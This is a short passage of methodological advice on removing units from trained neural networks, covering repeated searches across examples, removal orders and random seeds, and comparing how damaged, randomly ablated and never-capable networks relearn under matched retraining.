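- Repeat the search with different examples and a different order of removal, and report which units appear every time. To make a claim about a type of network and not just one trained copy, repeat it on networks trained from different random seeds.
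- Record the damage before any retraining. Then retrain the damaged network, a copy with random units removed and a network that never had the capability, using the same data and number of steps.
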